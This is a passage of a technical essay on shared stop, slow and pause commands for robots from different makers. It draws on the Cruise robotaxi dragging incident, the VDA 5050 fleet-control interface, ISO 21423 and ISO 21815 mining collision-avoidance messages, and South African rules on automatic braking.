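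According to Exponent, the taxi hit the woman at 18.6 mph and stopped 1.78 seconds later, with her underneath. After about a twentieth of a second, it set off again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph.

Exponent found no hardware or software fault that could have contributed. The taxi's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, when the woman was in front of the car, so it wrongly pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was meant to end, but the software did not register this because of an error in its map. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

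Remote staff could not have prevented the second movement. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the timelines in the published reports and found that the remote centre connected within five seconds of the impact, when the taxi was already pulling over. The taxi stopped when its software treated a mismatch in wheel rotation as a fault. Otherwise, it might have dragged the woman up to 100 feet. Koopman argues that the taxi should at least have needed the remote centre's permission before moving again.

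Cruise already used graduated responses like those ARC-2 proposes, with five levels for technical faults, from finishing the day's work to stopping quickly in the lane. Such a scheme depends on choosing the right level, and the sensors may be least able to inform that choice after a collision. ARC-2 does not fully solve this problem. It says that a collision "may require" an immediate stop, so a taxi that misjudged the collision could still continue to its "safe intermediate state" at the kerb.

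The names of the responses were misleading too. Exponent calls the final stop "immediate", but it took three seconds from a speed of at most 7.7 mph, longer than the first stop had taken from more than twice that speed. Koopman points out that Cruise's definition describes this response as gradually slowing to a stop. He has a similar objection to "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for what the taxi was trying to reach by pulling over, because it means only a stable, stopped condition, which need not be the least risky one.

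### Naming the result and the deadline

A "stop" defined by its result and a deadline would suit balancing robots too. "Stand still within two seconds and stay there until released" means the same for a cart, an arm and a humanoid. The order to stay there matters as much as the deadline. In San Francisco, the taxi stood still for a twentieth of a second, too briefly for any bystander to send a command, so the rule against moving again has to be built into the machine.

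The robot's maker would supply the rest in a capability declaration, which would give the robot's safe state, the longest time it needs to reach that state, and how far away people should stay once it has. Going by the Siemens figures, the maker of the G1 might declare that it reaches a balanced stand within 1.3 seconds. The maker would also have to declare that the robot can still fall, and the nurse's handset could then warn her to keep her distance, which would be unnecessary for a cart with its brakes on.

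Some robots will be unable to stop safely by the deadline. A robot holding a patient should stop late rather than drop him, and it should report how long it needs to put him down safely so that people nearby can decide what to do in the meantime. Eide and Holt note that the EU's AI Act similarly requires a stop procedure that brings a high-risk system to a halt "in a safe state".

Letting makers declare their own safe states also lets them choose convenient ones. Cruise had decided for itself that its cars should end up at the side of the road. An independent laboratory would have to test each declared state in awkward conditions, including when the robot is in mid-stride, carrying a load or has just been in a collision. A few rules should also apply whatever the maker declares. The most important is that a robot that may have hit a person stays where it is until somebody has checked.

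## The pause and speed commands that warehouse robots share

Some factories and warehouses can already pause mobile robots from several makers with the same message. They use VDA 5050, an interface published by two German industry associations, the VDA for carmakers and the VDMA for mechanical engineering. VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), the full text of version 3.0.0, covers the messages between robots and fleet control, the central software that assigns the robots work and directs their traffic.

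VDA 5050, a voluntary interface, defines 29 actions that fleet control can request, from lifting a load to downloading a map. Robots that use it are required to support only three: startPause, stopPause and cancelOrder. Each of these either halts a robot or lets it resume. A shared safety language would need a similar compulsory minimum.

### From a pause message to a halted robot

Suppose a robot is carrying a pallet down an aisle at 1.5 metres per second, and fleet control wants it to wait. Fleet control publishes a message under an address called a topic, and a server called a broker passes it on to whichever machine subscribes to that topic. The address normally includes the robot's maker and serial number. For a robot with the maker's name KIT and the number 0001, it would be `vda5050/v3/KIT/0001/instantActions`, and the message might look like this:

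```json
{
  "headerId": 412,
  "timestamp": "2026-10-07T09:15:02.250Z",
  "version": "3.0.0",
  "manufacturer": "KIT",
  "serialNumber": "0001",
  "actions": [
    {
      "actionType": "startPause",
      "actionId": "pause-0087",
      "blockingType": "NONE"
    }
  ]
}
```

The header number increases by one with each message on the topic, so a gap shows that a message was lost, but only once the next one arrives. The action identifier lets fleet control match the robot's reply to this request. The blocking type specifies whether the robot may drive or perform other actions during an action, and is always "NONE" for immediate actions.

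The message has no field for the sender, the reason, the length of the pause or how quickly the robot must halt. The maker and serial number identify the receiving robot. The sender and the reason may not matter much in a warehouse with one fleet control, but in the hospital corridor the robot would need to distinguish the nurse from the cleaner and from a visitor playing a prank.

The robot replies in its state message, a regular report on its position, its speed, its load and any errors. It lists the pause request there with a status:

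- "RUNNING" means that the robot is preparing to pause. A robot that can pause instantly may skip this status.
- "FINISHED" means that the robot is not moving and has paused every action that it can pause. It also reports `paused` as true.
- "FAILED" means that it could not activate the pause, for example because a hardware switch overrode the request.

Any change in these reports triggers a new state message. Otherwise, the robot sends one at least every 30 seconds.

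The robot can halt before it reaches the next point on its route. Its other actions may continue, because the maker declares which ones the robot can pause. If a forklift's lifting action can't be paused, the fork keeps rising after the wheels have stopped. VDA 5050 distinguishes "driving", which concerns the robot as a whole, from "moving", which includes its load-handling devices. Read strictly, the robot must not report the pause as finished until the fork is also still. That would matter to someone with a hand near the fork, but only if the robot's programmers noticed the distinction.

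Fleet control can't set a time limit for a halt. Each robot has a factsheet, a machine-readable description that resembles the capability declaration a shared language would need. It gives the robot's maximum speed and its maximum deceleration with a full load. If the robot in the aisle can brake at up to one metre per second squared, it needs at least 1.5 seconds and about 1.1 metres to stop after the message arrives. It could need more, because it may brake more gently for a pause. The factsheet has no field for the longest stopping distance, which a person standing in the aisle would want to know.

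Whether fleet control may send a pause at all depends on the robot's operating mode:

| Operating mode | Who controls the robot | May fleet control pause it? | May fleet control cancel its order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Fleet control | yes | yes |
| Semi-automatic | Fleet control, with the speed set at the robot's own controls | yes | yes |
| Intervened | A person can take over at the robot's controls, and the robot keeps its order | no | yes |
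| Manual | A person at the robot's controls | no | no, the robot has already cleared its order |
| Start-up, service, teaching | Not fleet control | no | no |

This is reasonable in a warehouse, where the operator can see what is in front of the robot. But human operators also cause collisions. A third party's stop command would have to work in every mode that lets the robot move, or the sender would have to find out the mode first.

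### Who can end a pause

The stopPause action ends the pause, and the robot carries on with its order. Many robots also have a physical pause button, and the `paused` field is true whether the pause came from the button or from a startPause message. If the site's engineers configure it that way, stopPause can also restart a robot that somebody paused with the button.

A worker may press the pause button and kneel down to pick up a dropped box while fleet control has also paused the robot to let another one pass. When the other robot has gone by, fleet control sends stopPause, and the paused robot may set off towards the worker. The interface does not require this behaviour, but a single true-or-false field cannot record that two parties have paused the robot. A shared language would have to keep each party's restriction separate and let the robot move only after every party has lifted its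 restriction.

The robot reports emergency stops in their own field, which shows whether someone must acknowledge the stop at the robot or, for a stop that covers the whole facility, remotely. It also reports whether its scanner or bumper has detected something in its protective field. None of the 29 actions starts an emergency stop, so fleet control can see that a robot has made one but has to use a pause or a cancellation to halt a robot.

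### Cancelling an order

Pausing a robot can stop it sooner than cancelling its order. In VDA 5050, an order is a list of points, called nodes, and the stretches between them, called edges. When fleet control cancels the order, a robot that plans its own path must stop as soon as possible, but one that follows fixed lines may drive on to the next suitable node. The startPause command lets both kinds of robot stop without first reaching a node.

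When an order is cancelled, the robot also drops any action it has not yet begun, interrupts those it can, and completes the rest before reporting the cancellation as finished. Like the staged stops that Eide and Holt propose, this lets the robot finish an action that would be dangerous to abandon. In VDA 5050, however, the maker decides which actions those are.

After cancelling an order, the robot is idle and ready for a new one, so it may drive off again a moment later. The nurse with a wet floor should not want this command, although "cancel" sounds more final than "pause". A cancellation can name the order it applies to, and if the robot is working on a different one, it reports a failure and continues. This helps keep a late message from ending the wrong job. A safety command would need to apply to any order, since someone who wants a robot to stop doesn't care which one it is carrying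 out.

### What happens when a message gets lost

VDA 5050 uses best-effort delivery for orders, pauses and the robots' state reports, meaning the sender transmits each message once and gets no receipt. If fleet control sends startPause and receives no response, the robot may have missed the command, or it may have paused and its report may have been lost.

VDA 5050 classes its pause command, startPause, as idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect. Fleet control can therefore safely send it again. A command to pick up a load is not idempotent, because a robot that received it twice might try to pick up two loads. Any shared "stop" or "slow" command should be idempotent too, so that an anxious person can press the button five times without causing trouble.

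Orders have a different protection against lost messages. Fleet control releases only the first part of a route, which VDA 5050 calls the base. The robot may drive as far as the last released node and must stop there unless fleet control has released more by then. Normally, the next release arrives early enough for the robot to keep moving.

Fleet control cannot take back any part of the base, because the message might not arrive. It therefore has to treat the released route as already driven. VDA 5050 allows fleet control to cancel the order, but this is "also considered unreliable" for the same reason.

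If a robot loses its connection, it continues to the last released node. With 30 metres of released route ahead of it, the robot in the aisle would keep driving for 20 seconds after the connection failed. The broker would notify fleet control, using a more reliable form of delivery than the commands get, but fleet control could not halt the robot. Releasing less of the route at a time makes a disconnected robot stop sooner, but it also makes robots brake unnecessarily whenever an extension is slightly late.

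Letting robots continue through a brief loss of radio contact is a sensible compromise for keeping goods moving, but it is the wrong default for a safety command. Networks built for safety messages make a machine stop when expected messages fail to arrive.

### Slowing down inside a zone

VDA 5050 has no action for slowing a robot immediately. Fleet control can set a maximum speed for each edge of a route, but it can't change that limit on edges it has already released. To slow a robot that is already on its way, fleet control has to mark an area of the map as a speed-limit zone.

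Version 3.0 adds these zones for robots that plan their own paths, according to VDA (2026). There are ten types. Some block an area, some limit speed and others only encourage a robot to take another route.

A robot must already be at or below the limit when any part of its outline, including any load that sticks out, first crosses the boundary. It may speed up again only when no part is left inside. Where several limits overlap, the lowest applies. If the building sets 1 metre per second for the whole floor, fleet control sets 0.8 for an edge and a zone round the spill sets 0.3, the robot must drive at 0.3 or less. The rule works without ranking the parties that set the limits, the limits can arrive in any order, and a shared language could use the rule unchanged.

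But creating such a zone takes several steps. The zones for a map form a set with its own identifier, and the contents of a set can't change, so to add one zone round a spill, fleet control has to send a new set containing the old zones and the new one. The robot stores the new set but doesn't use it until fleet control sends a separate action to enable it. If that message gets lost, the robot keeps to the old zones and drives through the spill at its usual speed.

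VDA 5050 also does not specify how quickly a robot must slow down if it is already inside a zone when the zone takes effect, or what it must do if the limit is too low for it to follow. The factsheet gives the robot's lowest controlled speed. A robot that can't go below 0.4 metres per second would presumably have to stay out of the 0.3 metres per second zone, or stop if it was already there, but a programmer would have to work this out.

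Zones are optional in VDA 5050, and some robots can't process them. Each robot's factsheet lists the zone types it supports. So every robot can pause, but fleet control can't mark out a new area and count on every robot to slow down there.

The blocked zone is closer to a stop command for an area. It overrides every other zone type, and a robot inside one must stop and report a critical error. Fleet control could enable a blocked zone over the whole hospital corridor to stop every robot there that supports the type, without addressing each one. The robots might then be hard to get out, because they are not allowed to drive inside the zone. Somebody would have to move them by hand or lift the restriction.

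### Permission that expires

A robot must not enter a release zone without permission, even if its released route leads through the zone. Before it reaches the boundary, it adds a request to its state message. Fleet control can grant, reject or queue the request, and can later revoke a permission it has granted. If no answer arrives in time, the robot stays outside. A lost message therefore delays the robot but doesn't let it enter without permission.

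A permission can also carry an expiry time, which fleet control can extend by sending a new one. A robot that has not entered by then must stay out, even without a further message from fleet control. The robot's clock must agree with fleet control's, though. If the robot's clock is ten seconds slow, the robot may enter up to ten seconds too late.

Revoking a permission early is harder. Suppose fleet control has given a forklift permission to enter a loading bay, then sends it a revocation so that another robot can use the bay. Until the forklift reports the permission as revoked, fleet control must treat it as still granted, because the message may not have arrived and the forklift may be driving in. If fleet control admitted the other robot as soon as it sent the revocation, the two could meet in the bay.

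The same caution should apply to a third party's command. After the nurse presses "stop", her handset should show that it has sent the request, and show "stopped" only when the robot confirms that it is standing still. Until then, she has to assume the robot is still moving.

If a robot's permission for a zone ends while it is inside, the robot follows the zone's preset instruction to stop where it is, continue, or evacuate. The evacuate instruction is VDA 5050's closest equivalent to the "leave" command that the firefighters in Jersey City needed. But fleet control has to choose the instruction when it defines the zone, so it can't decide between "stop" and "leave" when it revokes the permission.

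VDA 5050 gives conflicting instructions for handling a revoked zone request. Under the chapter on zones, the robot removes the request from its state message. Under a later chapter, a robot already inside the zone marks the request as revoked and keeps it until it has finished stopping or leaving. A robot also removes its request when it leaves a zone normally, so one whose maker followed the chapter on zones could be standing in the loading bay while its state message suggests that it has left.

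A careful fleet control system would also check the robot's position. If the zone's instruction is to stop, the robot also reports a "release lost" error until it leaves the zone or regains permission. Fleet control needs these checks anyway, because a robot also removes its requests when a person takes over at its controls, even inside a release zone.

The field for fleet control's decision also has two names, `responseType` in the chapter on zones and `grantType` in the table that defines the message. If fleet control sends one name and the robot expects the other, the robot won't find the decision. Missing a new permission is harmless because the robot waits outside the zone, but the robot would also miss a revocation. Programmers can check their messages against files that the associations publish alongside the text, but the text takes precedence where the two differ.

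Programmers will probably find and correct such slips during installation, when engineers test the robots with their fleet control. A robot that first receives a command from the nurse's handset in a corridor has had no such test. A shared language would need one definition for each field and a test that fails any product that uses a different one.

### Neither a safety standard nor a secure one

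VDA 5050 sets no safety requirements and "shall not be regarded or applied as a safety standard". Fleet control sends a pause to manage traffic, so the robot's scanner and brakes have to protect people whether or not the message arrives.

VDA 5050 also leaves security to whoever sets up the broker, who usually encrypts the connection and gives each robot its own certificate. The standard recommends these certificates and defines an action for updating them. It requires the robot to download new certificates over a secure connection because "the sender of the instantAction cannot be verified". The sender of a startPause command can't be verified either, so a robot can't tell fleet control from any other machine that the broker allows to publish on its topic. The broker's settings therefore determine who can pause the robot.

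The hospital couldn't solve this by giving the nurse's handset access to the broker, because the handset could then send any message the broker did not specifically block, including an order to drive somewhere. It would be safer for the handset to contact the contractor's fleet control, which could check the request and send the pause itself. VDA 5050 covers only the last step, from fleet control to the robot. It excludes links between fleet control and building equipment or other outside systems.

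### ISO 21423 and the MassRobotics standard

ISO published *Robotics — Industrial mobile robots — Communications and interoperability* (ISO 21423) on 14 October 2026. The standard sets requirements for communication among industrial mobile robots, their fleet managers and other equipment, such as lifts, automatic doors and alarm systems. A factory's building system could therefore exchange messages with the robots under the same standard as the fleet managers.

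Its scope states that the document is not safety-related and contains no safety requirements. The draft that ISO sent to its members for comment already excluded them. Robots could still accept an ordinary pause, as they do under VDA 5050. A fire alarm could perhaps also tell robots to clear a corridor, but the fire brigade could not rely on the standard to ensure that they did so in time.

ISO 21423 would not help in the hospital either, because it covers only workplaces where the people are working-age adults and the public has no access or is not reasonably expected to be present. It also excludes medical, consumer and military uses, and robots on public roads. Much of the need for a command that strangers can send arises in the places the standard excludes.

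The MassRobotics standard, from a robotics organisation in Massachusetts, is older and more limited. Its working group started in 2020, when robot fleets from different vendors had no standard way to share information, according to Process Online's *Open-source AMR interoperability standard released*. The group met monthly for a year to define the data that robots should share, with input from companies including the logistics firm DHL, according to Robotics 24/7's *MassRobotics Publishes Interoperability Standard for Autonomous Mobile Robots*.

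Andrew Singletary of 3Laws told TechNewsWorld that the MassRobotics standard focused mainly on state and status. The floor-scrubbing robot in the hospital could use it to get the delivery robot's position and speed and plan a route around it, but could not send it a command to wait.

Robot makers can agree on sharing information more easily than on accepting commands. A maker gives up little control by publishing its robot's position, but if it lets an outsider pause the robot, it has to consider who is responsible for a late delivery or a blocked exit. This may be part of why the first common standard among competing makers in the United States dealt with status information.

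### A vocabulary for what robots intend to do

Singletary and Daniel Theobald, who created the MassRobotics standard, lead a working group that is compiling a common list of tasks robots can use to describe their intentions. The list describes tasks rather than how a robot moves because the group intends it for wheeled, legged and flying robots. Makers would not have to reveal how their software works.

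The group has to decide how long to make the list. According to TechNewsWorld, a broad framework leads to a complex vocabulary that is hard to implement, while a narrow one can't support the variety of robots in use. Singletary says finding the balance is one of the harder challenges.

Choosing a shared list should be easier for safety commands than for intentions, because everything that moves can stop and nearly everything can slow down. A list of intentions will always be incomplete, since new robots keep taking on new tasks. VDA 5050 also offers a way to combine a short list with a long one. It makes three actions compulsory, defines 26 more for robots that can use them, and has each robot declare which of these it supports. Makers can add their own actions where no existing one fits. A shared safety language could start by making "stop", "slow" and "release" compulsory, and leave others,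 such as "evacuate", to robots that declare them.

The commands could still be more useful if robots also shared their intentions. If the delivery robot had announced that it was carrying emergency supplies to a cardiac patient, the nurse might have moved her bucket and let it pass. Singletary also points out that a person on one side of a building may be visible only to the robots nearby. If those robots passed on what they detected, a robot further away could slow down before its own sensors picked up the person.

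### Evidence from mixed fleets

Public evidence that robots from many makers can work together under these standards is still weak. *InOrbit.AI Demonstrates the Future of Multi-Vendor Robot Orchestration and Physical AI (2026)* announces a live demonstration at the Automate trade show in Chicago in June 2026, organised with A3. It involved eight companies: Ati Robotics, Kärcher, Neura Robotics, Omron, Peer Robotics, Quasi Robotics, Unitree and InOrbit, which supplied the software that coordinated the robots.

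InOrbit presented the demonstration as a practical reference for ISO 21423, which was still a draft. Its chief executive, Florian Pestoni, helped write the standard. The company says that earlier standards were built around central control, whereas ISO 21423 allows several fleet managers to work side by side. This would suit a site where each contractor brings its own robots and software, since one fleet manager could send a pause request to another.

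InOrbit published the announcement on the day the show opened, so it includes no results, such as which messages the robots exchanged, which messages failed, or which fields the companies had interpreted differently. InOrbit's software also connects to each vendor's fleet management system. Such software can translate between vendors that use different terms, so a smooth demonstration would not show that the robots themselves shared a language.

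Version 3.0 of VDA 5050 is also too new to have much of a track record. In VDA's announcement, Andreas Scherb of the VDMA says the associations are keen to see how well it works in specific applications. Commenters on the draft improved the text before its release, but they did not catch that it uses two names for fleet control's decision.

A more informative trial would send startPause to a loaded robot from each maker and measure the time until both the wheels and the load stopped. The testers would then drop some of the messages, disconnect a robot halfway along its released route, and revoke a permission while a robot was inside the zone. They would also need to publish the failures, because the next maker could learn more from those than from eight robots that all stopped on command.

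## Machines that obey another maker's safety device

On some mine vehicles, a safety device from one company can brake a truck built by another. The device, called a proximity detection system, detects people and vehicles near the truck. It can predict a likely collision, but the truck maker's control system operates the brakes, so the device has to send that system a command. ISO's *Earth-moving machinery — Collision warning and avoidance* (2021), a technical specification (ISO/TS 21815-2), defines the messages. A device can use them to slow a truck, stop it or keep it standing still. These commands would cover most of what a nurse would want from a robot in a hospital corridor.

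These devices are common in South Africa. By its own figures, the supplier Booyco Electronics had a total of more than 6,000 vehicle systems and had equipped more than 56,000 people with tags, mostly underground (Lourens, 2023). A detector that finds a tag does not have to recognise a person in a camera or radar image.

### Eight commands for a truck

ISO's specification lists eight commands, which it calls actions:

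| Command | Effect on the vehicle |
|---|---|
| Slow down | Slows the vehicle |
| Controlled stop | Starts a controlled stop |
| Emergency stop | Starts an emergency stop |
| Stand down | Brings the vehicle to a halted state |
| Motion inhibit | Keeps a stationary vehicle from moving |
| Apply propulsion setpoints | Puts stored limits into effect, such as a maximum speed or minimum braking |
| Bypass propulsion | Bypasses the propulsion system |
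| No operation | Does nothing |

Three of these commands leave the truck standing still, and their definitions barely distinguish them. The emergency stop command, for example, is defined as a process that "initiates an emergency stop on the machine", which does not specify how hard the truck brakes. The truck's maker chooses the method, as a robot's designer would choose the stop category, so a controlled stop may take five seconds on one truck and ten on another. The device therefore can't determine from the command's name alone whether the truck will stop in time.

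The setpoints are more exact. The truck's controller has storage locations, called registers, which the device can read and sometimes change. The device might store a maximum speed of 10 km/h, which takes effect only when the device sends a separate command. A shared "slow" command for robots could include the speed, so that one message would be enough.

The motion inhibit command keeps a stationary truck from pulling away, for example when a driver climbs back in without seeing a mechanic kneeling in front of it. A delivery robot parked against a wall poses the same danger to a child who sits down in front of it. The truck may have to be stationary to accept the command, so a device that must stop a moving truck and hold it there may need to send two commands. A single command would be enough if "stop" also required the machine to stay stopped.

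A truck may also accept an emergency stop only up to a certain speed, presumably because braking a loaded truck too hard could make it slide or tip. Above that speed, the device has to use a gentler stop.

Another instruction returns the truck to normal operation and cancels any action in progress. This works well enough when the truck has one device, but if it has two, either could cancel the other's stop, as can happen with a pause in VDA 5050.

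All these commands concern driving forwards and backwards. For an excavator, the specification covers only travel in a line, so a device could stop the tracks while the arm kept swinging. A robot with an arm on a moving base would need a "stop" that covered both the arm and the base.

### Connecting the device

Suppose a mine fits a detector to a new haul truck. The two connect through a 12-pin plug that powers the detector and carries two data wires and two wires for an override switch. The data follow the format of SAE J1939, a messaging standard for heavy vehicles.

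After the truck starts, the device identifies itself using a sequence the two makers have agreed on. It may send the protocol version and the truck's model and series. The truck's controller can ignore all other messages until this exchange succeeds, after which it allows the device to send commands.

Next, the device reads from the registers which of the eight commands the truck supports, since a truck need not support all of them. The registers therefore partly serve as a capability declaration.

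The truck reports back that it has carried out the command, that an error occurred, or that it doesn't support the command. It can also send data about its own movement, which helps the device assess the risk of a collision. However, the companion standard ISO 21815-3, *Earth-moving machinery — Collision warning and avoidance* (2023), describes the device's command as a "recommended" action that the truck's control system accepts, and notes that acceptance does not imply any feedback to the device. A shared language would have to make the report compulsory because, while a driver can feel whether the truck is braking, the nurse's handset could show only what the robot reported.

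The 2021 specification does not require a device to prove its identity. An annex describes how a device could enrol with an authority, pair with a truck and open a secure session, but ISO labels the annex informative, so makers can ignore it and still comply. The cable gives some protection against forged commands because an intruder would have to reach the plug, but a robot that accepts commands by radio lacks this protection.

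### Broken links and driver overrides

After the negotiation, the device must keep sending an empty message within a set interval. A timer in the truck counts down between messages. If it reaches zero, it sets a communications-error flag, which clears when communication returns to normal. As long as the device keeps sending these messages, the truck can tell a device with nothing to report from a broken cable.

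However, a flag does not apply the brakes. The general part of the ISO series, which India has adopted word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Earth-Moving Machinery — Collision Warning and Avoidance* (2024), requires a system to inform the driver if it detects a loss of its function. That is a reasonable minimum for a machine with a driver. A delivery robot has nobody to inform, so its timer would have to work as a watchdog, triggering a stop when an expected message does not arrive.

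The driver can also overrule the device, if the truck has an override switch. The switch uses two wires in opposite states:

| Wire A | Wire B | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| closed | open | override off |
| open | closed | override on |
| open | open | connection fault |
| closed | closed | external fault |

If wire A breaks while the override is off, both wires are open and the device registers a fault. Both wires have to change before the device registers an override, so no single broken or short-circuited wire can switch off the protection. It ignores any state that lasts less than a tenth of a second.

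The general part distinguishes the driver's override from a longer stand-by. A driver can suspend the system by a deliberate action, and it returns to normal automatically once a set condition applies. Only an authorised person can put it in stand-by, for instance with a key or password, and only an authorised person can end the stand-by. The system can't enter either mode on its own, and the driver must always be able to see which mode it is in.

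Robots would need both arrangements. A nurse might have good reason to let a robot past her own wet-floor warning once, and a technician might have to disable outside commands for an afternoon of repairs. Mine operators know who their drivers are, but nobody has yet decided who would hold the override for a contractor's robot in a hospital corridor.

### South Africa makes automatic braking compulsory

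South Africa required mine vehicles to brake automatically before ISO had published any of these documents. Its *Regulations Relating to Machinery and Equipment* (Department of Mineral Resources, 2015) apply where there is a significant risk of collision. The vehicle must detect a nearby pedestrian and warn both the driver and the pedestrian. If neither acts, the vehicle must slow to a safe speed and then brake without human help.

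The minister left out the automatic steps for diesel vehicles when the rest took effect three months after publication. They came into force on 21 December 2022, according to Mining Weekly's *Trackless mobile machinery one of mining’s burning issues, ENSafrica webinar hears*:

| Vehicles | What they must detect | Warnings compulsory from | Automatic slowing and braking compulsory from |
|---|---|---|---|
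| Electric and battery-powered, with a few exceptions such as shovels | pedestrians | 2015 | 2015 |
| Diesel, underground | pedestrians | 2015 | December 2022 |
| Diesel, in open pits | other diesel vehicles | 2015 | December 2022 |

The delay lasted almost eight years but ended abruptly. A lawyer at the firm ENSafrica recalled that the notice appeared while people were still Christmas shopping. It took effect immediately, with no transition period, which left some employers in a precarious position.

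The regulations describe the sequence but don't define "safe speed" or "vicinity", and they don't mention the messages between device and vehicle. A mine could comply with any interface that worked. This meant the government didn't have to choose a technology in 2015, but it left makers free to build interfaces that work with only one partner.

The regulations require a diesel vehicle's braking system to "fail to safe", which they define as being designed to perform its intended function without harming anyone and without human intervention. A detector with a cut cable cannot literally meet this definition, because it can no longer detect anything. The practical reading is that the truck should slow or stop when it loses contact with the detector. A law on robots would be better if it named the required response and set a time limit for it.

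Deaths prompted the new rules. In a parliamentary reply that People's Assembly (2015) published, the department called accidents with these vehicles a major contributor to fatalities in mining and said it expected the rules to reduce them. South African mines reported 16 deaths involving such vehicles in 2021 and 17 in 2022, according to Mining Weekly. Those figures predate the diesel braking rule, so they can't show whether it works. They suggest that seven years of compulsory warnings had not solved the problem, although the totals include every kind of accident with these vehicles.

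### How far ahead a truck must detect someone

ISO 21815-3 divides the distance a truck needs to stop short of a person into parts. The truck covers the first parts while the device detects the person and assesses the risk, the driver or the truck's controller acts, and the truck brakes. The last part is a margin between the stopped truck and the person.

ISO illustrates this with a truck going down a 10% slope at 40 km/h. The device takes 0.3 seconds, the response to it takes another 2.5 seconds, and the truck then needs 130 metres to stop. The truck covers about 31 metres in those 2.8 seconds, so the device has to detect the person at least 160 metres away, plus the margin. The figures are only an example of how to present the information. ISO also lists a stopping distance of 30 metres from 10 km/h, but steady braking from a quarter of the speed would take about a sixteenth of the distance,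 or 8 metres.

The truck covers most of its stopping distance while braking, but a small robot would cover most of its distance before it began to brake. If the warehouse robot took 2.8 seconds to respond while moving at 1.5 metres per second, it would travel about 4 metres before braking and about 1.1 metres while braking. With that delay, better brakes would hardly help the nurse.

### Tests in workshops and mines

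The general part of the ISO series requires the system integrator, who combines the truck and the device, to repeat each performance test three times. The surface must be hard and dry, with a slope of no more than 3% across the direction of travel and normally no more than 1% along it. Rain and strong wind must not affect the result. These conditions make tests repeatable, but the Bureau of Indian Standards' text describes them as minimum requirements that don't represent every situation. Passing the tests doesn't show that a truck can stop on a wet 10% ramp, for example.

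Turner (2023), in *PDS Project Summary*, gives run-by-run results from an Australian coal mine. The testers hung a miner's cap lamp from the roof mesh and recorded how far from the machine's tail it was when the swinging boom stopped:

| Direction of swing | Runs | Stopped at about 800 mm | Stopped at 300–400 mm | "Human and machine interaction then stopped" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 6 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
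| Right to left | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The last column presumably means that the machine reached the lamp before it stopped. If so, two of the eleven runs failed, even though the testers had secured the lamp so that it could no longer rotate. A person standing where the lamp hung could have been hit both times. Eleven runs are too few to estimate a failure rate, and they can't show whether the detector, the message or the machine's own controls caused the failures.

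The supplier, Strata, then tested the mine's modified cap lamps in its workshop, with generators on a moving trolley, and found no obvious problems. A workshop test may miss faults that appear underground, so a conformance test for robots should include some runs in the buildings where they will work, such as a hospital ward with its lifts, metal beds and radio equipment.

South Africa set up more systematic testing. Mining Weekly's *Functional specification for proximity detection systems in sight* (2017) reported that in January 2017 the country's Mine Health and Safety Council was working with the University of Pretoria on a test facility. The university's *UP's Vehicle Dynamics Group employs smart transportation technology for improved mine safety* shows one of the group's tests, in which an underground loader approaches a pedestrian dummy. According to Electricity and Control (2022),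 Booyco described testing that moved from simulation to one vehicle and then several on working mines. Booyco, which was describing its own product, reported "positive results" at some surface mines but gave no numbers. Stopping distances and failed runs would be more useful to anyone designing a similar scheme for robots.

### Who is responsible for the stop

The mining arrangement gives each party a different task:

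| Party | Task |
|---|---|
| Device supplier | Detect people and vehicles, send the command, and state the device's typical delays |
| Vehicle maker | Decide which commands the vehicle accepts and how it brakes |
| System integrator | Assess the risks of the combination, test it and record the results |
| Mine | Provide the system and write procedures for using and maintaining it |
| Driver | Remain responsible for operating the vehicle safely |

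The integrator tests its own work, and no independent body has to certify the result. Conformance tests and audits appear only in the optional annex on trust. Adding the device must not lower the performance level of the vehicle's original safety controls, which is a useful rule for robots too.

ISO leaves responsibility with the driver on the grounds that current technology can't prevent a collision in every situation. South African law requires the employer to provide the system. In practice, employers will rely on the vehicle makers to design and supply it, according to Engineering News' *TMM anti-collision system regulations may have implications for mining equipment OEMs*. Under the *Mine Health and Safety Act, 1996* (Acts Online), the mine's code of practice must also cover installing, operating and maintaining these systems where they are required.

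Vehicle makers also protect themselves. According to *Proximity Detection Options on Joy Machines* (Webster, 2023), Komatsu, which makes the Joy range of mining machines, strongly recommends fitting a detection system when it overhauls a machine. The customer owns the machine and may decline, but then acknowledges that it has chosen another, equally effective way to manage the risk.

A delivery robot has no driver to hold responsible. If it brakes on the nurse's command and a trolley carrying a patient runs into it, the robot's maker, the contractor, the hospital and the nurse could each blame another. The mining documents are little help here because they were all written for machines with a driver or for a mine that employs everyone nearby.

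### Why mining companies and makers agreed

One reason to want a common interface was cost. Without one, each detector supplier had to approach each vehicle maker separately. Ten suppliers and ten makers could need a hundred different connections, but with a shared interface they would need only twenty, one per company. EMESRT, a mining-industry group concerned with equipment safety, held a workshop in Australia in October 2015 to start work on an international protocol. Lourens, who explained its purpose to Mining Weekly, expected the protocol to let any detector communicate with any vehicle.

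The result falls short of that. ISO says its specification is not intended for "plug-and-play" use, and it lets each pair of companies agree on the details it leaves out. They can even develop the opening negotiation for exclusive use on one machine. The hundred connections are now easier to build, but they may still require a hundred agreements. Vehicle makers also don't have to use the interface. Webster describes a simpler, hardwired one on Komatsu's machines, with a warning zone and a stop zone. Even so, ISO confirmed the specification after a review in December 2024.

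The companies still had more reason to cooperate than robot makers do. A mine buys both the truck and the detector, so it can refuse to buy a truck that won't accept the detector's commands. In the hospital, the contractor buys the robot, and the nurse who needs to stop it has no say in the purchase. South African mines also had a legal duty with no comparable equivalent for robot makers.

Mines are also simpler. The employer can train everyone on the site, give them tags and keep other people out. Mine trucks differ greatly in size, but nearly all can slow down and stand still without falling over. General-purpose robots vary far more, and so do the people around them.

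One part of the arrangement could still work in a hospital. The contractor could fit each delivery robot with a small receiver from an independent supplier, connected by cable like the detector in a mine. The nurse's handset would communicate with the receiver, which would check her authority and pass on "slow" or "stop". The robot's maker would only need to support the commands sent over the cable, and a different company could update the radio and the list of authorised people. The contractor would otherwise have little reason to pay for the receiver, so the hospital would have to make it a condition of access to the building.

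## Getting the command there in time

A mine truck gets its commands through a cable, but a delivery robot would usually get them by radio, on a network that also carries patient records and visitors' videos and sometimes loses or delays a message. VDA 5050 uses best-effort delivery despite this, because a late pause mainly holds up traffic. With a safety command, the robot must detect that something has gone wrong and still stop in time.

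### Checks at both ends of an ordinary network

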